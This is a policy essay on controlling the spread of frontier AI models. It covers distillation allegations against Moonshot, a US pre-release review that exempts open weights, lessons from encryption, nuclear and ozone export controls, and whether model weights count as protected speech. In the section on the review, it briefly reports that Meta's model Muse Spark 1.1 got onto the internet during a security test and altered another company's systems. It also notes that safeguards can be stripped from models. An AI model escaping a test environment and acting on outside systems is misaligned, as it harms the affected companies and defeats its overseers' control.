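On 22 July Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government might impose sanctions or put Moonshot on the Entity List if it confirmed a theft of intellectual property. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive American goods and technology. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it practically certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the list. China's Ministry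 of Commerce replied that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, and spoke of "AI hegemony".

Even if Moonshot distilled Fable, Fable is unlikely to be the main source of K3's abilities. Fable 5 came out in June, became unavailable on 12 June and returned on 1 July, so the public had had access to it for less than four weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected many of Fable's answers in that time, but could have used them only in the last stages of K3's training.

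Older Claude models may have contributed more. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models through millions of exchanges. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, four million exchanges would supply the four billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, so the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. Lambert thinks distillation explains only a small part of K3, but this is an outsider's informed guess. Moonshot knows how much distillation contributed but has an incentive to understate it, and Anthropic and the US government have reasons to exaggerate it.

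Sanctions would have come too late to contain K3, because other people already had copies of its weights by the end of July. Sanctions could still make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model.

### A review that leaves out open weights

Meanwhile, the US government was setting up a voluntary review of new models. President Trump had signed an executive order in early June, about ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under its framework, developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials described the details to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on 4 August. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the tests of hacking ability would be classified, that the order did not require the government to publish the framework, and that the framework would probably exclude companies with less advanced systems.

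At the same meeting, officials said that open-weight models were exempt for now but that the government was considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* guessed that the administration wanted more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to an industry campaign led by Nvidia, which aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models and, in his view, went beyond that aim.

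MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses can expect a letter like Anthropic's. If so, the exemption creates a bad incentive, because a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights, the one form of release it cannot undo. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the exemption it could do so without a government review.

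Reviewers of open models could strip out the safeguards themselves and test the version an attacker would use. This answers the usual objection, that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them. That is true but does not help much, since the owner of a closed model can at least cut such people off.

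A review also needs consequences for models that fail. MacCarthy would ban them, since American law applies to Hugging Face and the servers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For foreign hosts and customers, he proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks where both countries have an interest.

He also thinks the United States gave up a bargaining chip. It could have made passing its safety tests a condition for selling any model in the country, open or closed. That could have put pressure even on companies that give their weights away. Moonshot, for example, also sells subscriptions, and by June its recurring revenue had reached $300 million a year. The threat would be weaker against a developer that relies on Chinese customers or state money.

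### Where an export control can still work

In September 2026 Khawam argued that this record does not justify giving up on export controls. He directs AI policy at the Law Reform Institute and was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade. He claims that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints", places a technology has to pass through before it spreads. The events of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well controls would work at different chokepoints.

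| Where the control applies | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it ran short of computing power | Chinese companies have smuggled in restricted Nvidia chips |
| Closed weights | The government can act before anyone has a copy | In June 2026 the control list had no entry for them |
| Hosted access | Anthropic complied within hours | Americans lost access too, and the legal basis is doubtful |
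| Individual answers | Existing law already covers some technical information | The company has to recognise such answers among millions |
| Published weights | None of the events gives an example | The published exclusion applies, and nobody can recall the copies |

Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put a temporary entry on its control list, with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models worry the government. That would be fairer than a secret letter to one company and would give developers time to prepare. Congress could settle the argument about prompts by passing the Remote Access Security Act. With several months' notice, a company could build a system to check its users' nationality, so the next order would not have to shut out Americans.

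These repairs would mostly strengthen American control over American companies. Against a Chinese developer, the United States can restrict chips. It can also restrict access to the American models the developer might learn from, in case distillation matters more than Lambert thinks. Restricting chips looks more promising, since Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

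## What did earlier controls on software and dangerous goods achieve?

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was the software that most worried the US government in the 1990s. For most of the decade, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, largely through its own rules. By contrast, governments agreed on common rules for nuclear equipment and for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including rules on what members could sell to non-members.

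### American controls on encryption

Until 1996 the State Department's Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons, included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Exporters needed a licence for these products. An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 13 days, but would need about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

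In late 1996 the Clinton administration gave the Commerce Department control over civilian encryption exports. Companies could now export some software with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for products with "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user unlock the data. The rules already covered deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Denning and Baugh's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (1999).

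The best-known bypass involved PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann rushed to release it for free in 1991 because a Senate bill called for communications companies to give the government readable copies of messages. PGP soon spread abroad, and the government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann suggests that the case made PGP more popular.

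MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library, and pointed out that readers could scan the pages back into a computer. In September 1995, Michael Hortmann, a mathematician in Bremen, was scanning them. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann (1995) noted in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that international booksellers didn't seem to care.

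Two years later, PGP Inc. printed the code for a new version of its software in a typeface designed for scanners, as former employee Gene Hoffman recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020). Activists took the 12 volumes (6,000 pages) to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

PGP's supporters exported its code as a printed book because the American government controlled encryption programs even when anyone could download them. Nobody will take Heron's weights out of Country A this way, since one terabyte would fill 400 million pages of small print at 2,500 bytes a page. Heron's training code would still fit in a book. Today's American rules exclude published material from control, including weights that the owner has put online, so nobody would need to print those weights to export them.

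### What foreigners could get elsewhere

The controls also did little to stop foreigners from writing their own encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms with longer keys than the 56-bit American standard, DES. The team judged foreign products to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

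The survey shows that foreigners had alternatives, but not how many people used them. The team found products by searching the web and posting requests to mailing lists, and counted each product equally regardless of how many users it had. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied against the controls, partly funded the survey. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had the opposite interest. Their 1996 study found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers had no good way to tell how strong a product's encryption was.

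Some foreign companies benefited greatly from the controls. The German company Brokat sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years of its founding, it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the US government, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. Baltimore Technologies, in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that routed traffic from an American browser with 40-bit encryption through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the browser and still avoid the American limit.

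In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would relax the rules on encryption exports, and it issued the new rules on 14 January 2000. Companies had to submit a product for review before selling it and report their exports afterwards. The government still required a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says that the market for security products had "grown and changed". The administration was also under pressure from Congress and the courts. Committees in both houses had sent forward bills on encryption exports, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says that Congress took no further action on them. In May 1999 an appeals court had ruled against the controls in the *Bernstein* case.

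### What the encryption controls did achieve

The controls did have an effect, despite the example of PGP. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for years the browsers that American companies exported came with weak 40-bit keys. The 1996 government study found that the controls may also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software, which would have affected customers at home. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by civil liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and spread of encryption. Campaigners had a reason to exaggerate the harm, but the government study gives some support to their claim.

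So the United States got several years of delay and weaker defaults. That helps an intelligence agency a lot if it wants to read the ordinary messages of millions of people, because it gains from every month in which most of them use weak keys, even if a few thousand careful people have PGP. A government that restricts Heron is instead worried about a small number of people who will take trouble to get a dangerous model. They resemble PGP's users more than they resemble someone who never changes a browser's settings.

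Software also kept weak settings after the policy ended. In 2015, security researchers found that they could still force many browsers to fall back on the weak keys used under the export rules.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States coordinated some export controls with other countries in the 1990s. During the Cold War, it and its allies had done this through a committee called COCOM, which they dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China.

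The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of goods, and each then controls those goods under its own laws. Any member, including Russia, can block a new entry, but the members still updated the lists at their December 2025 meeting, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*. Each member decides alone whether to license an export, and reports certain sales and refusals to the others, usually every six months. If Country A refused to let a foreign customer have Heron's weights, Country B could license the export of an equivalent model to the same customer, and Country A might learn of it months later.

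The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software "in the public domain", as well as public-domain technology. An older copy of the text, *General Software Note*, defines such software as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and adds that copyrighted software can qualify. An open-weight model whose licence lets users pass on copies seems to fit this definition. If the members added model weights to the list without changing this exemption, they would control closed models but not open ones, as the Diffusion Rule did.

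The members could rewrite the exemption, but only by consensus. They could perhaps also interpret it narrowly. Weights still on the developer's servers are not yet in the public domain, so a member might require a licence for the first upload. However, the members exempted free software partly because they doubted they could control it. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that one test for adding an item to the control list is whether governments can control its export effectively.

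The members treat encryption more strictly than other software only when it is for sale. Their lists exempt software that shops sell to anyone, unless it is encryption software. Free encryption programs such as PGP can still be exempt as public-domain software, so the United States went further than the common rules required when it controlled them.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China. The group describes its rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a document from the IAEA, the international agency that inspects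 nuclear sites.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group demands more of buyers than Wassenaar does, though on paper it is no stronger. Its guidelines are not legally binding, it decides by consensus, and each member issues its own licences. Since 1992, members have agreed to supply reactors, enrichment equipment and other listed items to a country without nuclear weapons only if it lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities, including those that use no imported equipment. The buyer must also pass on the same conditions if it resells the goods (VCDNP, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). When one member refuses to sell a dual-use item, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale, so that a buyer can't as easily go from one supplier to the next.

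The Zangger Committee, an older and narrower group of suppliers, first had to define what it would control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricted exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material, but didn't define it. Fifteen countries took from 1971 to 1974 to agree on definitions and procedures, and the committee, which now has 39 members, last amended its list in November 2025, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). An AI agreement could not take three years to produce its first list. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 5 × 10^23 after three years to cover the same capability.

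The nuclear rules have failed at times. In the early 1990s the suppliers learned that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed equipment for a secret weapons programme. The group responded with a second list, for dual-use goods. In 2008 it made an exception to its rules for India, a large potential customer that has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. India had agreed to put its civilian plants under inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

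Many countries outside the suppliers' group also resent it. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes complaints from developing countries that export controls violate their right to peaceful nuclear technology. China sponsored resolutions on the subject that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024, even though China belongs to the group. Countries without a frontier AI developer would probably make similar complaints about controls on AI.

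Supply conditions work because the buyer keeps needing the supplier. A reactor's owner needs fuel and spare parts, and can't simply copy the reactor. Someone who has Heron's weights needs nothing more from Heron's owner. A hospital's promise not to pass the weights on might have some value, but a single employee with an external drive could break it. Hosted access is closer to the nuclear case, since Heron's owner can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions.

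### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut back on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Each country had a reason to stay out of the agreement, because it could keep using CFCs while the others protected the ozone layer, and its factories could take over the business that members gave up.

The members responded by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required them to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later imports of products containing them. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the relevant technology and to stop subsidising exports of equipment for making the chemicals. A non-member could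 avoid the import bans by showing that it was following the treaty's rules.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the threat of these bans made countries join, and that members never had to carry it out. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained from the bans, which would have prevented *leakage*, the movement of production to countries without the restriction. They would have had less reason to believe a threat that would hurt members if carried out.

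The members had also planned to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. Experts decided that this was impractical because inspectors could not tell from a product whether its maker had used CFCs. Governments would have the same difficulty with software written with the help of a restricted model.

Barrett gives the trade ban only part of the credit. Rich countries paid developing countries' costs, and had put $2.27 billion into a fund for this by July 2007. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and CFC makers were well placed to sell them. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries that opened up to trade ratified amendments to the treaty faster. This fits Barrett's account, although a correlation can't show that trade was the reason.

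### When joining becomes worthwhile

A made-up example shows how a trade ban can change a country's decision about whether to join a treaty. Ten countries trade with one another, and the trade between any two is worth $1 billion a year to each. Obeying the treaty costs a country $3 billion a year and benefits every country, including itself, by $1 billion. Without a trade ban, a country loses $2 billion by joining, so it prefers to let others join.

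Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that *k* other countries have joined. A country that stays out trades with the 9 − *k* other outsiders and gets the benefit that the *k* members produce. A country that joins trades with the *k* members, gets the benefit from *k* + 1 countries, and pays $3 billion:

*staying out = (9 − k) + k = 9*

*joining = k + (k + 1) − 3 = 2k − 2*

| Other countries that have joined | Value of staying out ($ billion) | Value of joining ($ billion) |
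|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 16 |

It is against a fourth country's interest to join a treaty with three members, but once there are six, every country still outside wants to join. Getting the first six members is difficult, and a minimum-participation clause can help. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries have ratified it, the first ones risk nothing by signing early. The seventh can choose between $10 billion with the treaty and $9 billion without it.

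The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, also required a minimum level of ratification, but Barrett finds that this clause did little to change what countries did. Kyoto had no trade ban, so once enough countries had ratified it, the rest could stay out without losing anything. Countries whose ratification the treaty needed could also demand concessions. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting rules for themselves before they would ratify.

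How long a restriction on AI models lasts depends on the nearest unrestricted developer, so a sensible clause would require particular countries to join, not just a certain number. The United States and China would have to be among them. Neither would then have to restrict its own companies while the other's were free to publish, but each could hold up the agreement to win concessions.

The members would still need something to withhold from outsiders. Model weights would not work, because an outsider can publish its own models for free and download everyone else's. Members could refuse to buy hosted access from developers in non-member countries, which would hurt companies that sell subscriptions, such as Moonshot. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Barrett warns that severe trade restrictions can look illegitimate and lead to retaliation, and China could certainly retaliate.

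### Weights and chips

| What governments tried to control | Physical bottleneck | Copying | Suppliers | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | None | Almost free | Companies in dozens of countries | Products with key recovery, which many foreign customers distrusted |
| Nuclear equipment | Nuclear material and specialised plants | Slow and expensive | Mostly in 48 countries that coordinate | Reactors under inspection |
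| CFCs | Chemical plants | Impossible: a factory must make every tonne | A limited number of chemical companies | Other chemicals |
| Model weights | Chips, mostly for training | Almost free | Several countries, and more as costs fall | Hosted access with safeguards |
| Advanced AI chips | Very specialised factories | Slow and expensive | A handful of companies | Rented computing power that the owner can monitor |

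Once AI model weights exist, they look most like encryption software. Controls can delay their spread and change what ordinary customers use, but determined people will get around them. However, far fewer groups can supply a substitute for an AI model than could for encryption software, since one programmer could write PGP.

CFCs also had a better substitute than model weights do. A refrigerator with a different chemical in it keeps food just as cold. Hosted access is safer than sharing the weights, but it does not replace them for governments and researchers who want the weights themselves. The ability that makes Heron useful to someone repairing software also makes it useful to someone breaking into it.

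Chips have most of the features that made the nuclear and ozone rules workable. An exporter can attach conditions to them, require the same conditions on resale, and refuse to supply a country that won't accept them. But a government that stops selling chips gives up a great deal of money, which wasn't the case with CFCs. Its threat to cut off supply is therefore believable only if it thinks the models a country outside the agreement would train with those chips are worse than the lost sales.

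The nuclear suppliers also extended their conditions beyond the equipment they sold. Under the Zangger Committee's rules, an importer outside the NPT must accept inspection of nuclear material that it produces in a plant for which it imported listed equipment. Chip exporters could similarly require a buyer to test any large model it trains on their chips before publishing the weights. If the buyer published without testing, the exporters could refuse to sell it more chips. But unlike nuclear material, the published weights could no longer be controlled through inspection or taken back.

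## Are model weights protected speech under the US Constitution?

To join an agreement against publishing frontier models, the United States would have to stop its own companies from publishing them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the same limit applies to the states. It does not restrict private companies. If Heron's owner were American, Hugging Face could refuse to host the weights for any reason, but a law that forced it to refuse might be unconstitutional.

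As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether model weights count as speech. Lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about computer programs.

### Speech and conduct

The First Amendment covers some actions as well as spoken and written words. Judges treat an act as speech if the person intends to convey a particular message and onlookers are likely to understand it. Burning a flag at a protest qualifies. The government can sometimes prevent even an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein give the example of a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year. The ban stops protesters from burning effigies, but it is constitutional because its purpose is to prevent wildfires.

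A court hearing a First Amendment claim first decides whether the Amendment covers what the government is restricting, and then whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. A federal appeals judge, Krause (2026), keeps these two steps separate in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. If the Amendment does not cover model weights, the government needs very little justification for restricting them. Even if it does cover them, the government may still win under intermediate scrutiny or under strict scrutiny, which is much harder to satisfy.

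### Four cases about code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper describing the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both, then refused to grant it. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that both the paper and the source code were speech. The court also thought that object code, the version a computer runs, was a protected "language".

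The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but on narrower grounds. Two of the three judges found that cryptographers used source code to state their hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check them. The third called source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The court gave no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence that anyone used it to express anything. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) incorrectly says that the court excluded object code from protection.

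The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the 1999 opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The dispute became moot before the rehearing, and a withdrawn opinion is not binding. The ruling would otherwise have bound the federal trial courts in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Lawyers can still cite its reasoning, and often do.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to share information and ideas about programming. It did not require evidence that programmers used the code to communicate. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It sent the case back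 to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Corley for posting, in both source code and object code, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, in New York, reasoned that programmers are speaking in the constitutional sense when they share code with each other, but not when they give commands to a computer. The judges accepted that shared object code could be speech too. But they ruled against Corley and upheld the copyright law that banned the program, because the law applied to what the code could make a computer do.

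The latest case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the company's legal fight after it settled an earlier dispute. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey who wasn't a licensed gun maker. Courts in Texas and New Jersey then disagreed for years about which of them should hear the company's challenge.

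On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for New Jersey and against Defense Distributed. The court accepted that code can be speech but held that judges must not assume it is, since "purely functional code" falls outside the First Amendment. They must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague. It listed many types of file, including some that the New Jersey statute didn't cover, such as text files about gun laws. It didn't explain which files the state had banned or what ideas those expressed, and the company declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The Third Circuit therefore didn't decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

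| Case | Source code | Object code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | Speech, as cryptographers use it | No opinion | Bernstein won |
| *Junger* (2000) | Speech | Not addressed | Sent back to the lower court |
| *Corley* (2001) | Speech between programmers | Speech between programmers | Corley lost |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | The company lost |

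Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Third Circuit's ruling. Its petition argues that a program's practical effects should matter only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, and courts still begin by treating them as speech. The company also cites a 2022 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed that code is speech. That remark carries less weight because the government had conceded the point. A federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's approach within about two weeks of the ruling.

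The Supreme Court's docket page for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, which usually means that at least one justice is interested, and the state filed its brief on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. It could also take the case without ruling on the question about code, because the petition separately asks whether New Jersey's courts should have sent the case back to Texas.

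### Who wrote the weights?

Weights are data that a much shorter program reads to turn a question into an answer, so they are not quite source code or object code. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, with other civil liberties groups and academics, relied on the encryption cases to warn the US government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered that those cases don't protect weights in general.

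His argument, which he developed further with Salib and Bloomfield, begins with how weights are created. Bernstein typed Snuffle himself and chose every line, but nobody chose any of Heron's trillion weights, because a computer adjusted them automatically during training. The three professors conclude that weights will almost never be the expression of a human being.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that people choose what a language model learns from. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms curate it. Paradis thinks a language model is another such collection. If so, a law that restricts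 its size or distribution should face strict scrutiny.

Developers also make deliberate choices after collecting the data. Anthropic's employees write a document of values, which the company calls a constitution, and train its Claude models to follow it. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) compares this with *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court classed custom wedding websites as "pure speech" because they would contain original words and images celebrating the couple.

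These arguments are strongest when a government objects to the views a model expresses. If Congress told Anthropic which values to teach Claude, it would interfere with the choices that Paradis and Özden describe. Banning the publication of Heron because it can help design a virus would interfere much less, since Heron's owner could still give it any political outlook the owner chose. The comparison with a collection is also imperfect, because Heron's users read new text rather than works that an editor selected, as they would in a poetry anthology.

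Paradis limits his claim to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein structures or the game of Go gets only whatever protection scientific data gets. A government mainly worried about biological weapons might want to restrict protein-design models first, and his argument would do little to protect them.

### Can anyone read them?

Rozenshtein next argues that weights can't carry ideas from one person to another, because people can't read them. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert would learn nothing from the weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that it took leading researchers months to begin to understand how one medium-sized model works.

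Model weights can express ideas to different degrees. Suppose an economist publishes a model in which a house costs $50,000 plus $2,000 for every square metre. The economist has used the model's two weights to state a finding that anyone can understand and dispute, and it would be hard to deny that the economist has expressed an idea. Heron's weights are at the other extreme.

Paradis objects that files people can't read often carry speech. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a CD, but the government can't ban the CD for that reason. The First Amendment also protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning. But a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, whereas Heron's answers depend on what the user asks, and its owner has not read most of them and might disagree with many. Paradis admits that language models transform their data far more than a CD does,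 and that they don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. He doubts that either fact matters under existing law, and he may be right, since the Supreme Court has never had to decide.

Researchers learn from weights, and Tse and colleagues noted that some research is impossible without them. One could therefore argue from *Junger* that weights are an expressive means of exchanging ideas about models. The law professor Orin Kerr objected to this kind of reasoning soon after the *Junger* decision. He wrote that if you invent a padlock, the best way to explain how it works is to hand one over and let people take it apart, and that robbing a bank is likewise a good way to teach bank robbery. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, he argued, everything would be speech. Krause adopted Kerr's argument in February and rejected the comparison with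 a musical score, because a score can't carry out a task by itself.

Kerr's padlock analogy is a good argument against the claim that weights are always speech, but it is less convincing against the narrower claim that they sometimes are. Suppose a university group finds that a small model stores dates in an unexpected way and publishes the weights with its paper so that others can check the finding. The group is using the weights much as Bernstein used Snuffle's source code. Heron's owner, by contrast, uploads Heron mainly so that people can run it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the university could win and Heron's owner could lose, even though both published the same type of file. A company or regulator would therefore have trouble predicting the result from the file alone.

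### What weights do and what they say

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein's last premise is that a law like SB 1047, the California bill they were defending, restricts weights because of what they do and not because of what they express. Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind even on source code, as in *Corley*. SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they could reasonably rule out certain extreme dangers, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Developers who couldn't certify this would have had to take precautions that are probably impossible once the weights are public.

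The premise fits hacking well. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network acts directly on the hospital's computers, without anyone having to read or believe anything. The program in *Corley* unlocked DVDs in the same way.

This argument works less well for biology. When a chatbot explains how to make a virus more infectious, it produces text that is dangerous only if a person reads it, understands it and decides to act on it. The same is true of a dangerous book. In *Corley*, the judges considered whether a program's message passes through the mind or will of the person who receives it, and the chatbot's explanation clearly does. A lawyer for Heron's owner could argue that the government is calling Heron's information a "function" to censor it.

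The three professors also argue that even if weights or answers are partly speech, courts have long allowed governments to restrict speech that is integral to a crime or that materially helps foreign terrorists. They think the capabilities covered by SB 1047 would almost certainly fall into one of those categories. This seems plausible for step-by-step instructions given to a terrorist, but Heron's weights also contain its ability to write poems and correct spreadsheets, and a ban on publishing the weights would restrict those abilities too. A court would have to decide how much harmless speech the government may restrict to reach the dangerous part.

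### Do users have a right to the weights?

Readers, as well as publishers, have rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, applied "code is speech" to AI models on 18 June 2026, six days after the letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos. It argued that activists and ordinary users need tools like these to express themselves, so restricting access raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It also accepted that AI models raise new questions and that serious cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules. The EFF was objecting to limits on access to closed models, not to limits on publishing weights.

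*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, starts from the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they hadn't known what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold argues that rules that frighten AI companies similarly reduce what their users can learn.

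Barthold's argument is about a model's answers, and applying it to the weights takes another step. Rozenshtein compares a model with a video game. The game's object code might not be speech, but the government can't ban the game, because people have a right to play it. If Americans have a right to use AI models, a ban on weights could violate that right by making the models unusable. But he adds that most people use models through a website and never need the weights. If Heron's weights were banned but people could still ask it anything through an app, they would lose little of what Barthold wants to protect.

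That reply depends on the app being available. If a government banned the weights and also shut down hosted access, as the Commerce Department in effect did to Fable for 18 days, users would have no way to get Heron's answers. Hosted access is also a poor substitute for someone whose questions the owner blocks, or who does not want the owner to see them. And an American who wanted to download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 could cite Lamont's case, since he also wanted something from China that his government thought harmful. The government would reply that a model, unlike Lamont's magazine, can break into a computer.

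### What courts have decided about AI so far

Barthold and the three professors disagree more directly about a model's outputs. Salib and his co-authors argue that these are not any human's speech, because developers design chatbots to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither the company nor the user believes. ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI prefers John. The professors still think courts would strike down a law against chatbots criticising the government, because they see a chatbot as a tool for expression, and the First Amendment gives such tools some protection, though less than it gives speech.

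Barthold thinks readers have a right to an answer whether or not a human wrote it. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to write, but that a model has no speech rights of its own.

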